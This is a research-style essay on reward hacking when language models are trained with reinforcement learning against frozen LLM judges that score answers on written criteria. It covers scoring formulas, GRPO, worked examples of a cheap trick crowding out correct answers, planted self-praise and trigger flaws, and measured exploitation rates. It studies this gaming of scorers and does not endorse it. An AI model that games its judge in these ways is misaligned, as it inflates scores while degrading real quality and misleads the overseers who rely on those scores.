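# Reward hacking against a frozen judge: can a model exploit a scorer whose weights never change?

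## How a model is trained on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy gets no correct answer to copy. The score is the algorithm's only measure of an answer's quality, so the policy learns to produce whatever raises it.

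A short program can score the answers to some questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the two usual cases. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known result. In programming, a compiler runs the code against test cases. No such program exists for scoring a research plan or an answer to a patient's question about chest pain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the quality of an open-ended answer depends on several things, including factual correctness, completeness, relevance and safety. The common substitute is a second language model, the judge, which reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict. Some teams also use judges in mathematics, to compare the policy's answer with a reference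 solution when a rule cannot.

The name for this second model varies between papers. Mahmoud and colleagues call it a "verifier". Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) call it a "grader" in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use both "judge" and "verifier" in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* All three terms refer to a model that scores the policy's answers during training.

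### From written criteria to one number

The simplest request to a judge is a rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the standard of quality implicit. The alternative is to hand the judge a list of written requirements, the criteria; most papers call the list a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer, and label each criterion by importance. The judge decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it (1) or does not (0). The score is then the weighted share of criteria met:

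score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a criterion's weight and each c is the judge's verdict on that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between questions with long and short lists of criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the list has one criterion of each kind: the answer tells the person to get emergency help (1.0), names the likely causes (0.7) and uses plain language (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0, so an answer that urges emergency help in plain language but names no causes scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. An answer that explains the causes in plain language but never mentions emergency help scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.50, the same as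 an answer that meets only the emergency criterion. With a weighted sum, an answer can miss the critical criterion and make up for it on easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls "compensation".

Mahmoud and colleagues vary the formula by allowing negative weights for things an answer should avoid, and credit the answer when the judge finds them absent. Gunjal and colleagues get much the same effect by wording these criteria positively ("avoids misinformation"). They also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single overall rating. This version gave their strongest results, though it doesn't show how the judge combines the criteria. The formula also covers the rule-checked case, which has one criterion of weight 1 and a program in place of the judge.

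Written criteria seem to make judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with preference pairs, which are two answers to one question with the better one labelled. Medical practitioners had approved the better answer, and the worse one was a deliberately altered alternative. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with the criteria than without them, and the smallest judges improved most. The improvement in small judges matters for cost because a training run calls the judge tens of thousands of times.

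### Group-relative training, step by step

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO grades each answer relative to other answers the same policy gave to the same question.

Take one question and let the policy answer it eight times. The policy picks its words partly at random, so the eight answers differ. The judge scores them. Say it accepts one answer, which gets a 1, and rejects the other seven, which get 0. The mean of the group is 1/8, or 0.125. Subtracting the mean leaves the accepted answer at 0.875 and each rejected answer at −0.125. The algorithm then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group, the usual measure of how far scores spread around their mean, which is 0.354 here. The result is the group-normalised advantage:

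advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result is 2.47 for the accepted answer and −0.35 for each rejected one. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on methods for updating policies, notes that the exact figures depend on a convention. The calculation above divides the summed squares by seven, one less than the size of the group. Dividing by eight gives 2.65 and −0.38.

Lyu and colleagues write the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of eight as √(7(1 − q) / (8q)), where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. One acceptance in eight gives the 2.47 above, while six in eight give only 0.54, so a rare success counts for several times as much as a common one. When the judge gives all eight answers the same score, every difference is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the spread is contested, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning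 from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop it because it favours questions on which the answers hardly vary in correctness. Without the division, however, questions that the policy usually fails but occasionally gets right carry less weight, and the policy may have the most to learn from those.

In the last step, the algorithm changes the policy's weights to raise the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. In the standard form, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If the judge accepts an answer because of one good sentence, the algorithm reinforces the padding around that sentence as much as the sentence itself.

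To keep the changes small, the algorithm clips the update once an answer's probability has moved too far from its old value, and most versions add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier copy of the policy. DeepSeekMath describes that penalty as the standard protection against over-optimising a learned scorer, but it is optional, and Lyu and colleagues leave it out of their runs. The cycle then repeats with new questions. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs uses 32 questions per round, with eight answers to each, for 300 rounds, so the judge scores 76,800 answers. Gunjal and colleagues use 16 answers per question, and DeepSeekMath uses 64.

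This arithmetic is the same whether or not the judge was right. If the judge mistakenly accepts a bad answer and rejects the other seven, the bad answer's advantage is still 2.47.

### When the score and the quality part ways

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but not the quality it is meant to measure. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) treat the judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term for features that the judge favours without good reason, and random noise. They define hacking as a rise in the average bias term over training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Under this definition, a run in which both the bias term and true quality rise is not hacking, even though part of its gain in score is spurious. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026)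 describes a more severe case, in which the average score rises while performance on the intended task declines.

The same researchers also tested a weakness they had planted themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. One judge scored the answers against those criteria, and a second added 0.5 to any answer that praised itself. During training, the model's answers filled with self-praise, and its total score kept rising after the first judge's score had stopped improving. The resulting model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, below the 42.8 it scored before training and the 47.4 reached by a copy trained without the bonus.

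That experiment was designed to show the ordinary score separately. Normal training has no separate measure of an answer's true quality, and the training score cannot be used to check itself. Researchers therefore use a reference judge, which is a stronger judge or a panel of them, to score samples of the policy's answers. Its verdicts are never used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use three models from competing companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and take their unanimous verdict on each criterion. The panel scores the same questions and answers as the training judge, with the same criteria and weights. Only the judging model differs, so any gap between the two scores must come from the judging.

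A panel of this kind is a better instrument, but it can still err. Its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, when compared with human graders in medicine and science. Human graders agree with one another about as well. If the panel and the training judge share a blind spot, the comparison will not reveal it. Some teams therefore add checks that do not rely on a language model. Lyu and colleagues work on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, where a hidden rule can serve as the reference. The rule matched a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 answers. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, and machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from before and after training. The experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals.

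A reference judge, in the strict sense, has no part in training. The "gold-standard judge" in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) does not quite fit that definition. It is a large model that evaluates the finished policies, but it also produces the labels from which the smaller judges learn to score, so its preferences reach the policy through those judges.

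### What stays fixed while the policy changes

Every training run updates the policy. The three main set-ups differ in whether the judge and the criteria also change.

In the simplest setup, the criteria are set before training begins and the judge is frozen, meaning its weights do not change. Both Mahmoud et al. and Goel et al. use this setup. Goel et al. had a language model extract ten criteria per research goal from published papers, and their judge is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. This copy grades plans written by later versions of itself, but it has an advantage because it sees the criteria and they do not. Checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan that satisfies an unseen list.

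The second arrangement freezes the judge and trains a rubric generator, a model that writes the criteria for each question. The generator is trained on preference pairs, and its criteria earn a high reward if the frozen judge, using them, scores the better answer of a pair well above the worse one. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy and a rubric generator in alternation on this principle. The judge's weights don't change during training, but the same answer can receive a different score because the criteria are part of the judge's input. In the chest-pain example, the answer without the emergency advice scored 0.50. Without the first criterion, it scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 1.0 = 1.0, although the judge's verdicts on the other two criteria are the same.

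In the third arrangement, the judge is also trained, often on preference pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* used 66,000 pairs for the model that scored helpfulness. An earlier model compared each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of the better and worse answers so that length would not decide the comparison. That scorer works without written criteria and was ready before the policy's training began. A scorer can also be retrained as the policy changes, because one fitted to old answers may misjudge new ones. *DeepSeekMath* tried this in 2024, using training data from the policy's latest answers with a 10% share of older data mixed in. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later family of models from the same company that has no separate judge. One network writes the answers and scores them against written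 criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

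## What freezing the judge's weights does and does not fix

Researchers freeze a judge partly so that its score keeps the same meaning while the policy changes. The argument that this makes the score safe to train on has three premises:

1. Frozen weights mean a fixed scoring rule.
2. Under a fixed scoring rule, the policy cannot influence its own standard.
3. If the policy cannot influence its own standard, a rising score is honest improvement.

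Each premise holds under some conditions, but frozen weights alone don't supply them.

The first premise is strongest when everything else about the judge is frozen too. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) kept a small judge's weights fixed and revised the wording of its criteria until its verdicts matched the known outcomes of past agent runs. They then froze the wording and set the judge's temperature to 0, which removes the random choice of words. They call the result a "measurement instrument", and a person can trace each of its verdicts to a named criterion. They use it to evaluate agents, not to train them. On simulated customer-service tasks, the judge still passed 11.5% of the runs that had failed, compared with 17.3% for a judge with generic criteria, a difference of only three runs. A completely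 fixed scoring rule can therefore still make errors, and those errors matter more once a policy trains on the score.

### The score moves when the criteria move

Li and colleagues write the score as a function J of three inputs: the question, the criteria and the answer. With a time index, the score at training step t is

scoreₜ = J(question, criteriaₜ, answerₜ)

J has no index because the judge's weights are frozen. The criteria have one because a rubric generator may write different criteria at different steps. Between an earlier and a later step, the score can therefore change for two reasons, which a subtraction separates:

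change in score = [J(question, old criteria, new answer) − J(question, old criteria, old answer)] + [J(question, new criteria, new answer) − J(question, old criteria, new answer)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the new answer under fixed criteria, and the second measures the effect of the new criteria on a fixed answer. In the chest-pain example, dropping a criterion doubled the score of an unchanged answer, so the first bracket is zero and the whole gain comes from the second. Freezing the judge's weights does not limit the second bracket, and Li and colleagues don't suggest that it does. They want the training signal to change, and they freeze the judge as an experimental control so that any improvement in the signal must come from the rubric generator.

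New criteria can also change how the judge applies the old ones. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues asked judge models whether a chatbot's reply broke a rule, showing them the rule alone and then as part of a longer ruleset. One reply told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice. When the same model, with unchanged weights, saw that rule among 57 from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, it found no violation of any of them.

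In almost all the inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient on a rule when it was part of a longer list. Every model tested became more inconsistent as the ruleset grew. One example comes from GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Given a reply that urged a "buzzed" person to take the wheel from a drunker driver, it flagged a breach of the rule on illicit behaviour when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57 rules.

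If a rubric generator's lists grow during training, a frozen judge may therefore become easier to satisfy. The size of this effect in training is unclear, because lists of criteria are usually shorter than 57 items and a judge that checks each criterion in a separate call is never given the others. Liao and colleagues found that clearer rules and further training of the judge both improved consistency, but prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Further training changes the judge's weights, so a team has to do it before freezing them.

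A frozen judge's scores still vary somewhat even when the criteria don't change. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and the randomness of generated text among the recurrent failures of frozen judges. Premise 1 is true when the criteria, the prompt template and the method of sampling the verdict all stay fixed, as well as the weights.

### How a policy can shape its own standard

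When a team writes the criteria before training and doesn't change them, the policy can't change them either, and premise 2 holds. If the criteria do change during training, the policy can influence them only if the revisions depend on its answers. For example, if a committee revised the criteria every month without looking at the policy's answers, the policy would have no influence over them.

Methods that train a rubric generator usually connect it to the policy on purpose. Li and colleagues' method connects them through both outputs and weights. The generator's preference pairs consist of the policy's own answers, and some pairs label a later answer as better than an earlier one. The criteria can then come to reward a habit the policy has recently picked up, whether good or bad. The same network is also both the policy and the generator, so an update that changes how it answers can change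 how it writes criteria. The judge is a separate, smaller model.

This influence has a practical benefit. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) compares two ways of continuing to train a rubric generator after the policy has improved. Training the generator on the current policy's answers gave larger gains, while training it on the original policy's answers could make results worse. Criteria written for an old policy's mistakes may not separate the new policy's good answers from its bad ones. Preventing the policy from influencing its criteria would ensure that premise 2 holds, but would lose this benefit.

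The usual word for this mutual adjustment is co-adaptation, though its use varies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a repeated cycle in which developers retrain reward models, rewrite principles or strengthen judges, and then optimise the policy against the new version. The survey also classes exploiting a judge's blind spots as co-adaptation, although a policy can exploit blind spots in a judge that never changes. The term is more useful if it covers only cases where the policy and some part of its scoring procedure change in response to each other during training. In this narrower sense, a policy that learns to exploit a frozen judge with fixed criteria is adapting alone, while a policy and a rubric generator that train on each other's outputs are co-adapting, even if the judge between them is frozen. Retraining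 the judge on the policy's latest answers is also co-adaptation, but fitting a scorer once before the policy's training begins is not.

Even with fixed criteria, the policy has one more way to influence the verdict, because the judge has to read its answer. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes experiments in which specially optimised text steered language model judges toward verdicts that an attacker had chosen. Such an attack does not change the function J, so premise 2 still formally holds, but the answer changes how the judge applies its instructions. Because researchers produced the text, the experiments are evidence that judges have this weakness, but not that policies discover it during training.

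### How training selects for a fixed rule's errors

Only Premise 3 remains when the judge and the criteria are both fixed. A good argument supports it when the judge's errors are random. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) group a policy's possible answers into recurring types and track each type's share of the output. Under GRPO, types that score above average gain share and types that score below it lose share. They suppose that the judge accepts every type of right answer at one rate and every type of wrong answer at another. As long as the rate for right answers is higher, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero, and the judge's errors only slow the fall.

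An experiment tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python programs while randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training and 20.8% after training on correct verdicts. With a checker that accepted 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, it reached 18.6%. When the checker accepted wrong programs more often than correct ones (60% against 50%), accuracy fell to 0.16%. A policy can therefore improve under a quite unreliable judge, at least over the 1,410 updates that the runs lasted. The runs were too short to show where training eventually ends up, so that claim rests on the mathematics.

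These random flips did not depend on a program's contents, so they did not push the policy toward any particular kind of wrong program. A language model judge, by contrast, makes many of its errors on particular kinds of answer.

Suppose the questions are hard and honest attempts succeed 16% of the time. The judge accepts 95% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones, so it accepts 0.16 × 0.95 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 19.4% of honest attempts. Another 2% of the policy's outputs use an empty trick, such as a confident phrase with no solution after it, and the judge accepts 90% of these. Over all outputs, the judge's verdict is correct 93% of the time, which would look respectable in any test before training.

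Now let training reweight the outputs by how often the judge accepts them:

new share = old share × acceptance rate / average acceptance rate

The average acceptance rate, which is also the average score, starts at 0.98 × 0.194 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.208. After one round the trick's share is 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.208, or about 9%. Four rounds go as follows:

| Round | Trick's share of outputs | Average score | True accuracy | Judge's accuracy |
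|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.21 | 16% | 93% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.26 | 15% | 88% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.41 | 11% | 69% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.67 | 5% | 38% |
| 4 | 90% | 0.83 | 1.5% | 18% |

The score quadruples while the policy loses nearly all its ability to answer correctly. The judge scores each kind of answer in round 4 exactly as it did at the start. Its accuracy still falls from 93% to 18%, because accuracy is an average over the answers it is given, and training has shifted those answers toward the kinds it gets wrong.

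The condition from the random-error model doesn't reveal the problem either. At the start, the judge accepts 95% of right outputs and 7% of wrong ones. By round 4, it accepts 83% of wrong outputs because most of them now use the trick. Right outputs almost disappear, even though the judge accepts them at a higher rate than wrong ones throughout.

The trick spreads more slowly on easier problems. If honest attempts succeed 76% of the time, the judge accepts 73.4% of them, and the trick has only a small advantage. After four rounds its share is 4%. Under this arithmetic it would still take over, but it would need about thirty rounds to reach 90%, and real training could improve the honest attempts in the meantime. The success rates resemble those in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where policies exploited judges only on the hard problems.

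The example makes the strong assumption that the policy can learn to use the trick more often but cannot get better at honest attempts. If training could reweight right and wrong attempts separately, right answers would outgrow the trick instead, because the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of tricks. After four rounds, the outputs would be 91% right answers and 9% tricks. Real training lies somewhere between these cases. The trick also has an advantage beyond its acceptance rate, because the same phrase works on every question, while the correct answer to one hard problem doesn't help with the next. A round in the example also differs from a step of GRPO, which makes smaller changes and divides by the spread of the scores.

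Training runs with planted errors suggest that this competition is real. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a verifier with a rule that made it accept wrong answers containing the trigger "python". When the rule always applied, training collapsed. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one model began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as well as it would have with an ideal verifier. A judge's error is therefore dangerous when the judge makes it reliably and the policy can produce it more easily than a right answer. Freezing the judge removes neither condition, and it keeps any reliable error in place for the whole run.

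### The theorem on unhackable proxies

The example covers only one judge and one trick. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally when a proxy, meaning any fixed substitute for the true reward, could be free of reward hacking. A frozen judge with fixed criteria is such a proxy.

Their definition compares how the two rewards rank policies. Let V(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

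V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreement, so an unhackable proxy can score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one higher, as long as it never reverses a ranking.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Leaving things out of the proxy can be harmless, but only when together they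 matter no more than any one thing it includes.

Even the better proxy fails once policies can act at random, because a policy can then trade a small gain on the proxy for a larger loss of something the proxy ignores. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0, so it ranks the first robot higher. The true reward is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second.

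The paper's main theorem generalises this. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region in which one can nudge every action's probability slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Then any two rewards that are unhackable on the set, and that each score some policies higher than others, must rank all its policies identically. The only safe proxies are a constant, which provides no training signal, and one that already ranks every policy as the true reward does. The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. It also covers the set of policies with near-optimal proxy scores, so considering only well-trained policies does not avoid the result.

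The proof is easiest to follow if a policy may choose randomly between two other policies at the start and then follow the one chosen. The proof starts with a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and mixes them in every proportion. Any other policy has the same proxy value as some mixture and the same true value as some mixture. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, each policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

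For a finite set of policies, by contrast, a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward can always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this second theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and if the true reward ranks one policy higher, any proxy that does not rank them equally must either keep that order or reverse it.

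The main theorem only partly fits language models. It concerns finite environments, and answers of limited length qualify if each stretch of text so far counts as a state. But the theorem also requires an open set of policies. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot independently adjust the probability of every next word after every text. The policies it can represent therefore form a thin slice of all policies, with no open region. Skalse and colleagues show that infinite sets of this kind sometimes allow useful unhackable proxies and sometimes do not, but they do not fully characterize which ones do.

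The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge. One tiny reversal between two policies that training will never visit is enough to make a pair hackable. A policy with excellent true performance and a low proxy score is also enough, though it is usually harmless because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out premise 3 as a general guarantee, but it does not establish how often a given judge will mislead a given policy.

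*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a developer would worry about. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's answers, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The worked example also meets this definition. At the start, the judge's verdicts have a correlation of about 0.79 with correctness, but the policy with the highest score uses the trick every time and answers nothing correctly.

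*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using the economics of incentives, where an agent neglects whatever its employer does not measure. It treats hacking as the expected outcome under any evaluation with limited coverage, and freezing a judge does not change its coverage. The paper recommends wider coverage of the qualities that carry the most risk.

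### What freezing does secure

Freezing the judge's weights rules out the possibility that a score rose because training made the judge more lenient. When one network both answers and judges, as in DeepSeek-V4, or when a team retrains the judge during the run, a higher score may reflect a better answer or a more lenient judge. With frozen weights, only the answers and the judge's other inputs can have changed.

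Frozen weights also make scores from different stages of training comparable, provided that the criteria and the prompt are the same. A team that has saved its old answers and old criteria can compute both brackets of the subtraction above and find out how much of a gain came from the answers. If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, the excess cancels in the comparison. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it cannot make the score rise while a stronger judge's score falls. But a judge's average bias can change even when its weights are frozen. In the worked example, the score exceeds true accuracy by 5 percentage points at the start and by 82 after four rounds.

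The third benefit is that one audit of the judge can apply to a whole run and to later runs with other policies. Lyu and colleagues fed their judges fixed strings, such as a lone opening brace, as answers to 471 mathematics problems and recorded how often each judge accepted them. These rates depend only on the judge and its prompt, so they still apply after the policy has changed. The judge's overall accuracy can change with the policy, because it depends on the policy's mix of answers. The audit also covers only the patterns someone thought to test, and new criteria require a new audit, since the same judge may apply them differently.

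## When the judge misapplies its criteria

The theorem on unhackable proxies does not show how far a policy can train on a fixed scorer before its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before judges with written criteria became common. Their scorers were reward models, which learn from preference pairs to give each answer a single number and stay fixed while the policy trains. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and a policy then trained on a small model's score. Because the gold model's score was defined as the true score, the researchers could compare it with the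 training score throughout.

The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α sets the early gains, and β sets how soon they turn into losses. The gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d is 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises it to 1.79. Larger scorers had a lower β, so a policy could train on them for longer and gain more, but with any positive β the gold score eventually falls.

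Purely random scoring errors would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a scorer equals the gold score plus simple independent noise, training partly selects answers with lucky noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the training score but never drops. They attribute the observed fall mainly to answers unlike those the scorer learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the scorer keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

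More labelled data improves a fixed scorer only slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and added the number of labelled pairs to the scaling law. In their law, the true gain grows with d up to a ceiling, which grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Doubling the ceiling therefore requires raising the number of pairs to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

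### One policy, two judges

A judge that checks written criteria might avoid this curve, because it can read what a good answer needs instead of inferring it from pairs. Mahmoud and colleagues tested such judges with fixed weights and criteria. They trained their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own criteria from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models.

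Each domain had two training runs that differed only in the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs considerably more to run. Both judges received all of a question's criteria in one call and wrote a short explanation before each verdict. The three models on the reference panel received the same instructions.

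An improving policy and an exploiting policy both collect new credits from the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at the criteria that the judge has just begun to credit, and check how many of them the panel rejects. They compare checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test questions per domain. A credit is new if the judge gives it at the current checkpoint and did not give it at the previous one. A new credit is incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is then

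exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

Suppose the chest-pain question has these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous checkpoint | Judge, current checkpoint | Panel members who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency help | 1.0 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Names three likely causes | 0.7 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why a heart tracing is needed | 0.7 | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
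| Uses plain language | 0.3 | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |

The first three credits are new and together weigh 2.4. Only the credit for naming causes is incorrect, so the rate is 0.7 / 2.4, or 29%. The credit for the heart tracing counts as correct because one panel member accepted it. A majority vote would have rejected it too, doubling the rate to 58%. The credit for plain language is also a judge error, but the rate excludes it because it is not new.

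### What training did to the error rate

The table shows the judges' accuracy before training and the exploitation rate during training. Accuracy is measured against the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's answers.

| Domain and judge | Agreement with panel before training | False credits, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
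| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting policy met only about 30% of the medical criteria by weight, so most verdicts were rejections. One false credit in ten verdicts therefore meant that well over one in ten credits was false. Before training, the weak judge gave two to four times as many false credits as the strong one. Over the training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues counted about seven times as many incorrect new credits under the weak judge, though this count used the stricter unanimous rule. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise reports that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the criteria are fixed.

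A rising exploitation rate is ambiguous on its own. If a policy runs out of honest improvements but keeps receiving false credits at the same pace, the rate goes up even though the policy has learned no new way to exploit the judge. The panel's score helps resolve this ambiguity. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science it went from 0.30 to 0.36 and then to 0.35. The policy improved at first, so a definition of hacking that requires true quality to stall or fall would not apply to that stretch. After that, the weak judge's score kept rising without a lasting gain in the panel's score. In all four runs, the training judge's score was highest at or close to the final checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop.

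The researchers also had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the medical policies on 1,000 questions from HealthBench. The policy trained with the weak judge started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. By those scores, it lost about 19% of its gain, although the paper's text gives 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge thus reproduced the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found, while training with the strong judge produced no clear fall during the run. The strong judge's policy did better on the listed criteria, but panel judges who compared whole answers without the criteria mostly preferred the starting model.

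Larger policies showed the same pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These policies scored higher with the panel, but their exploitation rates still started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, as the 7-billion-parameter policy's had. Gao and colleagues found something similar in 2022 with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the start. Both comparisons cover only about a fivefold range of sizes, and neither includes a policy more capable than its reference. Such a policy might find errors that the reference also misses.

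### How far to trust the panel

These results depend on the panel, whose members scored 79 to 81 against human experts on a test of about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using answers from older GPT-4 models. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science on the same test, so by this measure it is about as accurate as the panel's members. When the panel rejects a credit the strong judge gave, the panel may well be wrong, so some of the 15–28% is probably panel error.

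Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as incorrect only if all three members reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, but in the same test the unanimous verdict scored about 80, no better than a single member. Three models are also less independent than three people. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of scoring errors, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that the nine judges amount to about two independent votes.

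The weak judge's result is better supported. GPT-4o-mini scored only 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts. Also, a constant error in the panel would raise the exploitation rate at every checkpoint, so it could not by itself explain a climb of 26 points in medicine and 12 in science. Experiments with planted flaws depend less on the panel, because the researchers know where the judge is wrong. In the project that included the self-praise run, Wang and colleagues found that the policy exploited the planted flaw in six of eight settings.

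Chance is harder to rule out. Each run occupied 16 high-end processors for about a day and a half, so Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one run per configuration. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for the randomness of training, which can be large. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on mathematics problems in which five of ten repeats with the same kind of judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, so a single run could have made that judge look either harmless or disastrous.

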